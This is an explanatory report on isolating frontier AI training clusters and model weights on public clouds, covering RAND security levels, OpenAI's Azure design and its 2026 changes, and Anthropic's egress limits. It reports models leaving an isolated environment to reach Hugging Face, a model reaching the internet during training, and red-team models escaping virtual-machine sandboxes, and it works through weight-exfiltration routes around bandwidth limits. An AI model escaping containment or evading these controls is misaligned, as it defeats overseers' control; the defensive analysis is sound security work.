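# Separating frontier AI training environments on public cloud with accounts, projects and virtual networks

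## What is rented, and where a boundary can be drawn

The companies that develop the most capable AI models train them on clusters, in which thousands of specialized processors work on one calculation. Many rent their clusters from a public cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, which sells computing to many customers from the same data centers. Each customer is called a tenant.

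An AI laboratory has good reasons to separate parts of its computing. Researchers run untested code, the production service accepts requests from the whole internet, and office systems receive email, including phishing. None of these should provide an easy route to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

A laboratory with its own building can separate environments with locked rooms, switches and cables. On a public cloud, the provider owns the hardware, so the laboratory uses settings instead: accounts, virtual networks, permissions and organization-wide policies. An administrator can set up these boundaries quickly, but can also easily remove them by accident.

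### What the laboratory gets

In a rented training cluster, accelerators do the arithmetic. Most of these chips are graphics processors (GPUs). Providers rent them out by the machine, either as virtual machines or as "bare metal", where the customer's software runs directly on the physical computer. The machines listed in AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2* include some with NVIDIA's B300 or Rubin processors and some with Amazon's own Trainium chips.

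A special network connects these machines and is much faster than the ordinary one. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the training software spreads it over many, and the chips exchange intermediate results throughout the run. For this traffic, Microsoft equips Azure's GPU machines with dedicated 400-gigabit-per-second links that use InfiniBand, a networking technology from supercomputing. Such networks use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through the operating system.

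Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that the job saves at intervals so that it does not lose weeks of work in a crash. Each checkpoint contains a full set of weights, so anyone who can read the checkpoint folder can copy the model, possibly long before the laboratory considers it finished.

The last component is the control plane, the management interfaces that customers use to create the provider's resources, change them and give others access to them. Starting a machine, attaching a disk and granting a colleague access are all control-plane calls.

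The basic container for what the laboratory rents is the account, which holds resources and permissions. An identity in one account has no rights in another until somebody grants them, so separate accounts are the usual starting point for separate environments. A cloud organization groups a customer's accounts in a tree and applies common policies to them. These include guardrail policies, which limit what accounts may do but grant no permissions. A virtual network is a private address space inside an account, with its own routes, and a subnet is a range of addresses within that network. A bucket is a named container for stored files. A role is a set of permissions that a person, program or other account may take on temporarily. A private endpoint is an address inside a virtual network through which traffic reaches a cloud service without crossing the internet.

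| Concept | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Account | Project (nearest equivalent) | Subscription |
| Organization | Organization | Organization | Management groups |
| Virtual network | VPC | VPC network | VNet |
| Subnet | Subnet, within one zone | Subnet, within one region | Subnet, within one region |
| Role | IAM role | Service account with IAM roles | Managed identity with Azure roles |
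| Bucket | S3 bucket | Cloud Storage bucket | Blob container |
| Private endpoint | VPC endpoint | Private Service Connect endpoint | Private endpoint |

In the row for roles, the word "role" does not mean the same thing for every provider. On Google Cloud and Azure, it means a list of permissions that an administrator assigns to an identity. Programs run as a service account on Google Cloud or a managed identity on Azure. "Tenant" also has more than one meaning, because Microsoft's cloud also uses it for the customer's identity directory.

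### A route and a permission

Suppose a training machine in one account needs to read a checkpoint from a bucket in another. Its virtual network must have a route to the storage service, through a private endpoint or over the internet, and the firewall rules along the way must allow the traffic. In addition to these network checks, the storage service uses the credentials sent with the request to check whether the machine's role may read the bucket. On AWS, both the role's own permissions and the bucket's policy must allow a read from another account.

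Access requires both a network route and permission. A service refuses requests that lack permission, and it never receives requests that have no route to it, even if the sender has stolen valid credentials.

Network boundaries often do little to protect storage buckets, though. Cloud storage services accept requests at public internet addresses, so nearly every computer in the world can reach them, and only permissions protect the weights. Adding a private endpoint does not change this, because the public route stays open. To restrict access by network, the owner has to block requests that arrive any other way, using a condition on the bucket, a setting that turns off public access, or a service perimeter (a Google Cloud boundary that blocks calls to cloud services across a group of projects). The reverse weakness is common inside virtual networks, where an internal web tool with no login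 is protected only by limits on which computers can reach it.

Control-plane calls can change the outcome of either test. A caller with enough rights can join two virtual networks, add a route, loosen a firewall rule, rewrite a bucket's policy or let an outside account take on a role. Each of these can create a bridge, a working path between two environments that were meant to be separate. Some calls can expose data without any network path between the environments. For example, an administrator who shares a disk snapshot with another account makes the data available there. A diagram of two unconnected networks is therefore weak evidence of separation unless one also knows who is allowed to call the control plane on each side. The control plane is normally reachable from the internet, so administrators' logins are part of the boundary.

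### Around the job, rarely through it

The training network mostly rules out drawing account or network boundaries inside one large cluster. Such boundaries would be a convenient way to limit how much of the cluster a break-in on one machine exposes.

On AWS, the fast network uses a device called the Elastic Fabric Adapter. According to AWS, its traffic is not routable and cannot leave a virtual network or an availability zone (a data center or group of neighboring ones). Until July 2024 the traffic could not leave a subnet either, but AWS (2024) then allowed it to cross between subnets in the same zone. AWS's *Get started with EFA and MPI for HPC workloads on Amazon EC2* requires a security group, the firewall rule set attached to a machine, that allows all traffic between its members. Machines that train together therefore share one virtual network, with no filter between them on the fast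 network.

Google Cloud puts the fast traffic between accelerators on a separate virtual network. According to its *RDMA network profiles*, each such network is confined to one zone and has almost no way to connect to anything else. It does not support peering with other virtual networks, static routes, VPN tunnels, external addresses or private endpoints. Inside the network, all traffic is allowed in both directions by default. Some virtual machines support a limited set of firewall rules on this network, but the bare-metal machines support none. Defenders also cannot use Packet Mirroring, which copies traffic for inspection, to watch what the accelerators exchange.

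The fast network is strongly isolated from the outside, but it is only one of the networks each machine uses. Google Cloud requires every other network interface on the machine to attach to a regular virtual network, and AWS's limits on the fast network do not apply to ordinary IP traffic. An intruder who controls a training machine can read the weights from its memory and send them out through the ordinary interface, despite the fast network's isolation. Preventing this theft depends on the limits placed on that interface and on the role the machine uses.

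On Azure, a scale set is a group of virtual machines that the customer manages as one. Microsoft calls it the isolation boundary between workloads in the same cluster in its instructions for InfiniBand. Machines that need RDMA between them must belong to the same scale set or to the same availability set, a similar grouping. A scale set configured for this purpose holds 100 machines by default, or 300 on request. A laboratory can keep two jobs apart by placing them in different scale sets, but splitting one job across sets would cut the links it runs on.

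Permissions also work differently within the fast network. A machine that registers part of its memory for RDMA gets a key for it, and any peer with the key and the memory address can read or write there without involving a processor on the receiving side or a higher-level login. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) considers this arrangement suitable for trusted supercomputing clusters but risky in public clouds, where a leaked key or an overly broad memory region could let one tenant read another's data quickly and without detection. A training job is a trusted cluster in this sense, because its parts have to trust one another for the job to run at full speed.

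Finer separation then has to come from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, and from containers, the packages in which programs run side by side on one machine. Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer for AI research, is an example of the work this takes, though it is not a public cloud. Its operators wanted several tenants to share hardware under Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers in clouds. Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, report that Kubernetes network policies act on ordinary internet-protocol traffic and have no effect on RDMA. Without changes, containers on the same machine share its fast-network devices regardless of these policies.

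Isambard-AI's network separates traffic using a numeric label on each packet. The switches deliver a packet only to destinations in the same labeled group, and a privileged program on each machine, such as the scheduler's plug-in, decides who may use which label. User and group numbers were not a reliable way to tie labels to containers, because a program inside a container may be able to change them. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) instead ties network access to the container's network namespace, an identifier that the operating system controls from outside the container. Watson and colleagues had to extend the network driver and two software libraries and install several other components to adopt this method. Their version could give each workload its own label, but it had no working way for separate jobs to share one.

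Renting InfiniBand machines from a large provider spares the laboratory some of this. NVIDIA describes InfiniBand partitions as groups whose members can exchange traffic only with one another. Two partitions cannot be joined later by peering. On Azure, DRANET, an open-source Kubernetes component, can give each container only the fast-network devices allocated to it. These tools separate jobs from one another well enough, but the workers within a job still need to share a partition. They also normally read the same data and write to the same checkpoint store, often under one role. The practical course is to treat the whole job as one unit of trust, and to give jobs of different sensitivity separate clusters, networks and roles.

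### Whom the boundary has to stop

The separation needed depends on the attacker. The usual reference is a report by RAND (2024), an American research organization, on protecting model weights from theft. It draws on interviews with security specialists, government staff and people at AI companies. The report lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories and defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. A level 1 system should withstand amateurs. Level 2 adds professionals who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort, and level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. A level 4 system should withstand most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, and a level 5 system should withstand most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

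Of the 38 vectors, cloud boundaries help most against stolen credentials, attackers who expand their access step by step, misconfiguration, and stray copies of the weights in less protected places. They can also limit what a bribed employee can reach. They do little about physical access to the data center or flaws in how the provider separates its customers. RAND warns that extra effort against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

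Its advice on copies starts at level 2, where the organization keeps weights on servers and off laptops, and either prevents unauthorized copies or searches its network for them. At level 3, the organization stores the weights in a small number of centrally managed places. Training, research and production may each have a copy, but researchers cannot make another on their own. A deliberate full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

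Fewer copies help only if reading a copy is also difficult, so level 3 restricts the means of access. RAND offers three alternatives. The first is a narrow, reviewed interface, such as text in and text out. Narrowness can be hard to judge, because even if a function returns only a single weight by its index, a program could call it repeatedly until it had them all. The second option lets researchers run any code they like on a server that limits outgoing data to, for instance, 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or roughly a third of one percent of a one-terabyte model. The third is a room with no outside connections and no devices going in or out.

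RAND's example limits are not equally strict. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the weights per year, but also suggests a personal quota of one gigabyte a month. For a one-terabyte model, a single researcher using the full quota would exceed the 1 percent limit within the year, and fifty researchers acting together could extract the whole model in twenty months. RAND recommends a wide margin because a compressed copy may work nearly as well as the original.

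Level 3 also allows at most 100 people to have rate-limited access, 50 to have access to the isolated room and 20 to make copies. Some of the experts held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Restricting access also reduces productivity because, as RAND concedes, popular tools for debugging and for studying a model's internals need full access to the weights and don't work with any of its alternatives.

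Level 3 also calls for machines that no other organization shares and a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data. RAND gives AWS's government cloud as an example of such a network and explicitly rules out standard AWS. Read literally, this means an ordinary account in an ordinary region falls short of level 3 however well the laboratory configures it, although RAND presents its benchmarks as guidance, not as a standard. At level 4, critical protections must rest on hardware because RAND no longer trusts assurances from software. Accounts, roles and virtual networks are software settings from the customer's side, so they can provide much of the protection needed up to level 3 but cannot meet level 4 alone.

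In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of a task force on level 5, informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were between finishing level 2 and reaching level 3, with some much lower. No laboratory had published the facts needed to check this.

### Algorithmic insights

Model weights form a file, and a laboratory can decide where that file goes. In July 2026 RAND extended its framework from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models more capable or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that these generally cannot be isolated as a single digital object. The same training method may exist as code, in a design document, in a chat thread and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. Some insights fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. The report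 lists 44 attack vectors, 38 carried over from the work on weights and six new.

A thief who steals a weight file can use that one model immediately, while one who steals a training method can improve every model they build later, if they have the computing power, data and engineers to apply it.

An account boundary can enclose weights in a small account, with a few buckets and very few roles. The research environment can't be made as small, because engineers need the code to do their jobs, and much of the knowledge is on laptops and in office systems outside the cluster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartments, which limit how many people and systems hold a complete insight. At level 2, staff informally share on a need-to-know basis. Level 3 adds formal compartments, network segmentation and access rules that the identity system enforces, and the authors expect staff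 to start noticing the constraints. Level 4 adds cryptographic separation between compartments, and its production networks have no outside connection.

The two sets of levels need not match. A laboratory might hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks the weights are more likely to be targeted. Compartments also have to cover the laboratory's own AI tools, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase can show one team's restricted work to a user on another team who is not allowed to open the files.

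## OpenAI's research environment on Microsoft Azure

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) outlines how the company protected the clusters on which it trained its models. The design was built entirely on Azure. OpenAI has since changed much of it and now trains on other clouds too.

### The 2024 design

OpenAI developed frontier models in a series of separate research environments and considered unreleased model weights the most important thing in them to protect. Staff signed in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, which can require extra verification when a login looks unusual. They connected over a VPN, an encrypted link into a private network.

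Kubernetes assigned research jobs to machines. Its role-based access rules limited what each user and program could do in the cluster. An admission controller, which checks jobs before they start, limited containers' privileges and network access. Some higher-risk tasks ran under gVisor, open-source software that puts an extra layer between a container and the machine's operating system.

By default, OpenAI blocked all egress (traffic leaving the environment) except to destinations on an allowlist. It kept the list short by reaching cloud services through private links, Azure's form of private endpoint, wherever Azure offered them. These services included the storage accounts that held weights. A storage account is the Azure resource that contains a customer's blob containers and has its own address and network rules.

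OpenAI did not explain how it divided these environments among subscriptions, virtual networks or Entra tenants. That is a large gap for anyone who wants to copy the design, because the division of administrative rights determines how much an attacker could access with one stolen administrator login.

### One request for weights

A researcher who wants to load a checkpoint of an unreleased model needs more than a sign-in to open the storage account that holds it. The researcher searches for the storage in AccessManager, a service OpenAI built to handle internal access requests.

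In the 2024 version, GPT-4 then suggested roles that would give access to it. OpenAI wanted to steer staff toward specific roles, because those who cannot find the right one tend to rely on a broad role that gives them far more access than they need. Either the researcher or the people reviewing the request could reject a bad suggestion.

AccessManager sends the request to the approvers named in the policy for that resource. For storage containing weights, more than one person has to agree. The grant expires on a set date unless someone renews it.

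An approved experiment still has to pass the admission controller, and its machines reach the storage account through the private link. Azure then checks the job's credentials and role before it releases the weights.

The outline doesn't specify whose credentials the job uses. If they are the researcher's own, the job loses access when the grant ends. But long training runs often use an identity that belongs to the program. If that identity has permanent access to the weights, anyone who can start a job under it can read them without going through AccessManager.

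### A stolen login, a careless job and a rogue colleague

A thief who has a researcher's password must first get past Entra ID's checks, and then has only the rights the researcher holds at that moment. If the researcher has no current grant for weights, the thief has to request one, which gives the approvers a chance to notice. Expiry and multi-party approval are therefore the main defenses against stolen logins, but they do not help if the theft happens while a grant is active. In that case, the thief can read the weights from inside the environment, and OpenAI has to rely on the egress rules and its monitoring to keep them there.

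The egress rules are the most important protection against a careless job. If a researcher installs a software package that secretly tries to send files to an outsider's server, the connection fails whatever credentials the job holds, because the server is not on the allowlist. The rules do not prevent a job from saving a second copy of the weights in a less protected place within the same environment. RAND's advice to keep weights in a few central places addresses this problem, but OpenAI's outline includes no limit on copies.

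A rogue insider without access to the weights has to deceive or recruit the approvers to get it. An insider who already has access for legitimate work is much harder to stop, because they can pass the login, approval and storage checks without deceiving anyone. The allowlist limits where data can go, but an approved destination that accepts uploads could still receive stolen data. It also does not limit how much data leaves, whereas Anthropic limits the volume too.

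An infrastructure engineer could try to loosen the rules. OpenAI kept its infrastructure settings as code and required several people to approve a change before it was added to the deployed version. An automated system reapplied the expected settings with every change, usually several times a day, so any rule altered by hand should soon have been restored. OpenAI also restricted who could start or edit that system, which had access to secrets of its own.

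OpenAI withheld the details of how it detects intruders. It also did not give the number of approvers, the length of a grant or an allowlist. These details matter because a grant that lasts a day is a far stronger control than one that lasts a year, and the outline is consistent with either. OpenAI allowed exceptions to its rules and used other controls to compensate. It reported that an outside consultancy and its own red team (staff who simulate attackers) had tested the environment, but it did not publish the results.

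### Storage at training scale

Microsoft's customer story *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025) gives some of the missing detail about storage. OpenAI's training runs saved a checkpoint to Azure every several minutes, so the training cluster needed constant write access to the storage where the weights accumulated. A job recovering from a crash also had to read the weights back.

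OpenAI had also begun using much larger storage accounts. Previously, 1,000 petabytes of data had to be split across ten accounts, and staff had to remember what was where. Now one account could hold all of it. The 2024 design granted access to weights by storage account, so a larger account could give each researcher access to more data. Azure can also assign a role for a single container within an account, which would avoid this. But an account's network rules cover everything in it, so a mistake in them now affects ten times as much data.

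OpenAI copied data to wherever processors were free, using an Azure feature that transfers files directly between storage accounts, across regions or even tenants. The data does not pass through the research cluster, so the cluster's egress filter cannot inspect it. Permissions and the storage accounts' network rules have to control these copies instead.

Microsoft also reports that OpenAI encrypts its stored data itself, in addition to Azure's automatic encryption. Someone who obtained the stored files without OpenAI's key could not read them. The extra encryption does not stop an intruder who controls a job allowed to decrypt the files.

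### The changes of August 2026

OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, in July 2026, models under test left an isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. By August 18, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, the permanent access rights of people or programs. It applied its strictest rules to cybersecurity work and to Astra, a forthcoming model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities. Many of Astra's workloads were still paused.

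The fuller list came on August 26 in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Some of the changes were still in progress.

| | June 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Egress | Blocked except to an allowlist | A tighter list; no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk jobs, which may use only a cached service where needed |
| Private links | A way to keep the allowlist short | Also a possible way out, subject to limits |
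| Untrusted code | gVisor for some higher-risk tasks | Mandatory sandboxes based on virtual machines |
| Network enforcement | Network policies for workloads | One layer of controls at the sandbox and an independent one at the cluster |
| Changes to network rules | Several people approve changes to infrastructure code | Added controls to stop jobs and compromised services from changing their own boundaries |
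| Monitoring | Details withheld | A common baseline for identity, network and control-plane activity, plus sensors on machines and tripwires |

A sandbox is an isolated computer in which a model's code can run without affecting anything else. In the 2024 design, containers shared an operating system, and some had gVisor as an extra layer. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so code that takes over that system still has to break through another barrier to reach the physical machine.

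The change in how OpenAI treats private links is the most useful for other cloud customers. In 2024 OpenAI treated private links as a safety measure because they replaced routes over the internet. But a private link leads to a service that may have its own connections, and these can give a job with no internet access an indirect route out. OpenAI now tries to limit indirect routes that run through private links, shared services and cloud infrastructure.

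The 2024 outline focused on people who might steal weights. In the new design, OpenAI assumes that any job, service or machine might already be under hostile control, and it aims to leave few or no ways out even if an entire cluster is compromised. This much stricter standard requires the outer firewall to keep working when everything inside it has failed, which is why the independent second layer matters.

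OpenAI promised to further control access to weights but did not describe new approval rules, so it is unclear whether AccessManager now works differently. The reduction in standing privileges is the most relevant detail because it extends the 2024 idea of temporary access.

### From restricted access to offline training

On September 20, less than a month after OpenAI announced these measures, a configuration error let one of its models onto the internet during a training run. OpenAI paused its most advanced training until October 1 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*). The August report had not claimed that every change was complete, so the incident does not prove that the finished design would have failed, but it does show how much the boundary still depended on correct settings.

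OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes moving training into offline environments. Models in frontier training now search and browse a stored copy of the web. The August rule had allowed some research jobs live access case by case. OpenAI intends to keep the stricter rule until it has better safeguards. However, Constantin notes that complete isolation is not yet possible because some tests need outside connections to run and to be monitored.

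OpenAI also had teams of its strongest models attack the new environment. Some escaped from the small virtual machines meant to hold them. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including gVisor, which the 2024 design had relied on for its riskier tasks. The models found no easy way out that OpenAI's monitors would miss, though the company expects future models to find flaws it does not know about.

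This is a good reason to pair isolation with monitoring. In August OpenAI estimated that its new system for monitoring models' reasoning and actions added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covered. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November 18 this monitoring covered all internal uses in which models had tools.

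### Training beyond Azure

For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft required it to train on Azure. The companies renegotiated in 2025, and Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* lists OpenAI's major deals with AWS, Oracle, CoreWeave (a cloud company that specializes in GPUs) and Google Cloud, as well as its continuing deal with Microsoft.

The clearest case of a training site outside Azure is in Abilene, Texas. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that the site began operating on Oracle's cloud in September 2025 and had two of its eight planned buildings running by March 2026. It belongs to Stargate, the infrastructure program that OpenAI announced in January 2025 to train larger models, according to Fortune (2025). Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and the Rise of the Multi-Cloud AI Factory* (2026) describes OpenAI's partnerships with AWS and Azure as supporting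 both training models and running finished ones. The contracts with CoreWeave and Google Cloud are weaker evidence about training, because OpenAI could use that capacity to serve customers.

OpenAI will probably keep renting computing capacity for some time. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported in 2026 that the company had come to prefer leasing capacity to building its own data centers.

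Parts of the 2024 design should move easily to another provider, because Kubernetes and gVisor run on many clouds and AccessManager is OpenAI's own service. The private links and storage permissions are Azure features, so each new cloud needs equivalents, and engineers have to connect that cloud's permissions to the same approval process. Otherwise, someone who was refused access to weights on Azure could still have access to a copy elsewhere.

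OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable design for any other cloud, or to have confirmed that AccessManager controls weights there. The closest it comes is a promise about OpenAI for Countries, its program for building AI infrastructure with governments. Access will require OpenAI's direct approval, and OpenAI will review deployments in advance because some models may be too risky for some locations. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* requires that access to systems storing OpenAI's data be approved, and audited at least every quarter, but these terms apply to suppliers in general. An OpenAI job advertisement mentions automating identity management across Azure, AWS and Google Cloud, which suggests that OpenAI administers the three together but does not show what rules apply to weights.

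OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), published a month before the Azure design, called on cloud providers to isolate tenants strongly enough that a break-in at one could not expose another's weights. It also called for keeping weights out of reach of unauthorized cloud engineers and data center technicians, and for accelerators that could keep weights encrypted until they were loaded onto an approved chip.

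The August 2026 changes may apply more widely than the 2024 design did. OpenAI described its new network and access controls as covering research clusters generally, and its list of changes does not name a cloud provider. If the controls do apply that widely, the Abilene clusters, which run on Oracle's cloud, should have them too, although OpenAI has not described how it enforces them there.

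## Anthropic's limits on traffic leaving the systems that hold weights

OpenAI's allowlist restricts where data can go, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also restricts how fast data can leave. Because the weights of a large model fill terabytes, a cap on outgoing traffic can make stealing them take days or months, whereas a thief could still copy a password in an instant.

Anthropic introduced these limits in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed these protections, but it applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main ones among more than 100 new security controls.

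### The attackers in scope

ASL-3 was meant to protect weights against most attackers, including hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's employees. It also covered state-sponsored hackers, but only those using broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic left out state programs that specifically target it, as well as about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

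Anthropic's promise to stop employees excludes "sophisticated insiders", a group it defined as everyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. RAND's level 3, by comparison, includes insiders.

Anthropic had widened this exclusion on May 14, 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explains the change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current edition of its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It was worried about weapons scenarios in which large numbers of people use a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, than from theft, and that the few employees able to steal weights added little to the risk. This argument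 covers weapons misuse but not a rival that wants the weights for commercial reasons.

### Getting access to the weights

An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Under this system, which Anthropic calls two-party control, a thief who takes over one person's account still has to get past another person, and the security team has fewer active permissions to watch. Anthropic has not published how long a permission lasts or who may approve one.

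Programs also read weights, and people cannot approve every read by a service that constantly answers customers. Anthropic's October 2024 plans therefore combined approval for access by people with mandatory review of production code. An engineer could add code to production that copies the weights only if a reviewer missed it. The plans also called for research tools that do not give their users direct access to weights.

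Other controls make a stolen login less useful. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud identities, and rules that reject operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations. A thief with a valid credential therefore has to work from a machine inside Anthropic's environment, and any data they take must leave through a network exit where Anthropic can limit the transfer speed.

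### How long a copy takes

Anthropic has not published its limits, but we can calculate how long it would take to copy a model's weights out under a given limit. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

Thieves can shorten the transfer by taking less data. If they first compress each parameter to half a byte, the file shrinks to a quarter of its size, perhaps with little loss of quality. They might also choose to steal a smaller model.

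| Copy | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 GB | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| 100 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 200 GB | 3 minutes | 4.4 hours | 19 days |

These times assume that the limit applies to everything leaving the environment. If it applies to each machine separately, an intruder who controls 1,000 machines can send a different part of the model from each. At 1 megabit per second per machine, the full 2 terabytes leaves in 4.4 hours, and the compressed copy in 67 minutes. Large models are already split across many machines, so sending one in parts takes little extra effort.

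Keeping the same weights at several sites creates a similar problem. An attacker who had broken into twenty serving sites, each limited to 1 megabit per second, could copy out the full model in a little over nine days. The laboratory has to add up traffic across sites to notice this.

The limit also makes short-lived credentials more useful. A thief whose credentials expire after an hour could copy the 2-terabyte model twice at 10 gigabits per second, but only 45 gigabytes, or about 2 percent of it, at 100 megabits per second. Short-lived credentials help less against an intruder who has taken over a machine that already holds the weights in memory, because the intruder may not need to log in again.

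Slowing a theft helps only if someone uses the extra time to catch it. Anthropic says its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. In the long term, it aims to set the limit low enough that even an attacker who has otherwise compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. In May 2025 it called the controls preliminary and experimental. By February 2026 it had dropped the word "preliminary", but it claimed only that the limits made a large theft slower and easier to detect.

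### Ordinary traffic and the lowest workable limit

At 1 megabit per second, copying the weights out would take half a year. A laboratory might still choose a higher limit because computers holding weights have legitimate reasons to send data out.

Suppose a serving site produces a million tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes each, or 32 megabits per second of plain text before formatting or encryption. A limit of 1 megabit per second would shut the service down. A thief who hid stolen data in a tenth of that flow could take the 2-terabyte model in 58 days without raising total traffic much.

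Training clusters have less to send, but they still produce logs, performance measurements and requests for software, and researchers sometimes need to take results elsewhere. At 1 megabit per second, moving 50 gigabytes of results out takes more than four and a half days. Researchers facing that wait will ask for an exception, which a thief can also use. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its security controls as continuing work.

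A cap on volume is easier to work under than a cap on speed. A daily allowance of 10.8 gigabytes permits short bursts but slows a long theft as much as a constant limit of 1 megabit per second. RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for a single server is about 1,100 times stricter than either, but a whole cluster could hardly operate under it.

These differences are a good reason to keep training and serving in separate environments. If they share an exit, the training cluster gets a limit loose enough for customer traffic, whereas separate exits let the laboratory set a strict limit for training. Anthropic also found that imposing limits forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why. It says this made it better at detecting and responding to intrusions, a benefit that does not depend on the limit being low.

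### Where to put the limit on rented machines

The simplest place to limit the rate of outgoing traffic is each machine's operating system. But an intruder with administrator rights on the machine can remove the limit, and per-machine limits add up, as described above.

A stronger option is a gateway, where the laboratory gives the cluster no direct route to the internet and sends all outgoing traffic through a few firewall machines, ideally in a separate account. These machines count the total traffic and slow it down, and an intruder who controls only the cluster can't change their settings. But someone with enough control-plane rights could add a second route or give a training machine its own public address, and the firewalls wouldn't count any traffic that left that way.

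Automated tests can catch some of these changes. Anthropic tests new infrastructure code to check, for example, that two machines meant to be isolated from each other cannot exchange traffic. A laboratory could test for unexpected exits in the same way. Anthropic describes its bandwidth limits as "network-level" but does not reveal where it applies them.

Traffic to the provider's own storage needs separate treatment because it often travels through a private endpoint and never reaches the internet gateway. Applying the same 1-megabit-per-second limit to this traffic would also stop training, because saving a 2-terabyte checkpoint in ten minutes takes about 27 gigabits per second, some 27,000 times the limit.

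Exempting traffic that stays inside the cloud provider's network would make the limit nearly useless. Anyone can open an account with a public cloud provider and create a storage bucket. An intruder in the cluster could write the weights to such a bucket in ten minutes, then download them at leisure. The gateway would record no unusual traffic, because the data would stay inside the provider's network until it was out of the laboratory's control.

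The laboratory therefore has to count storage traffic as egress unless it goes to an approved bucket, and preferably block traffic to any other bucket. Anthropic's list of controls includes such a rule, which uses the cloud providers' policy systems to stop weights from being written to storage outside the company's security perimeter. The approved buckets also need protection, because the weights arrive there at full speed and a thief who could read them directly from the internet would bypass the cluster's limit. Anthropic's rules on network locations are meant to block such requests.

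The limit also doesn't cover copies that a storage service makes directly between buckets, such as OpenAI's transfers on Azure. Storage permissions have to block unauthorized copies, and the storage service's logs are needed to detect them.

### Can the provider's own staff take the weights?

A limit on network traffic offers little protection against someone with physical access to the server. In February 2026 Anthropic was serving its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, as well as directly. All three companies have their own AI ambitions and could profit from a competitor's weights.

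When Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude, a critic argued on a public forum that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. Under ASL-3, Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for those at cloud providers. The critic argued that if a senior executive at a provider ordered a theft, the provider's team could get nearly unlimited physical access to the machines. The team could alter access records or redirect a new copy of the model to a different computer, and then read the weights out of memory. Anthropic had published a paper on the hardware protections needed to prevent such attacks, and most data centers did not yet have them.

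The critic estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would judge an attempt worth the risk within a year. The critic's complaint was that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver, which made its other written commitments harder to trust. The critic did not call Anthropic's decision to use these data centers reckless.

Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that the company applied ASL-3 in all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions, but gave no details about individual partners. A second Anthropic employee answered that theft by a provider's leadership was outside the policy's scope, because the May 2025 change had excluded sophisticated insiders. Both replies can be true, since a company can apply all its controls at a provider's site without promising that they would stop the provider itself.

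Much of the dispute is about who counts as an "insider". If the word includes provider staff who can reach the machines, Anthropic has excluded many more people from its promise to stop attackers than readers would expect. The critic estimated 2,000 to 3,000 people, while most would have assumed 50 to 100. The second employee rejected that estimate as too high and had understood the exclusion to cover only people with authorized access to weights. On that reading, Anthropic still promised to stop attacks by a data center manager without that authorization.

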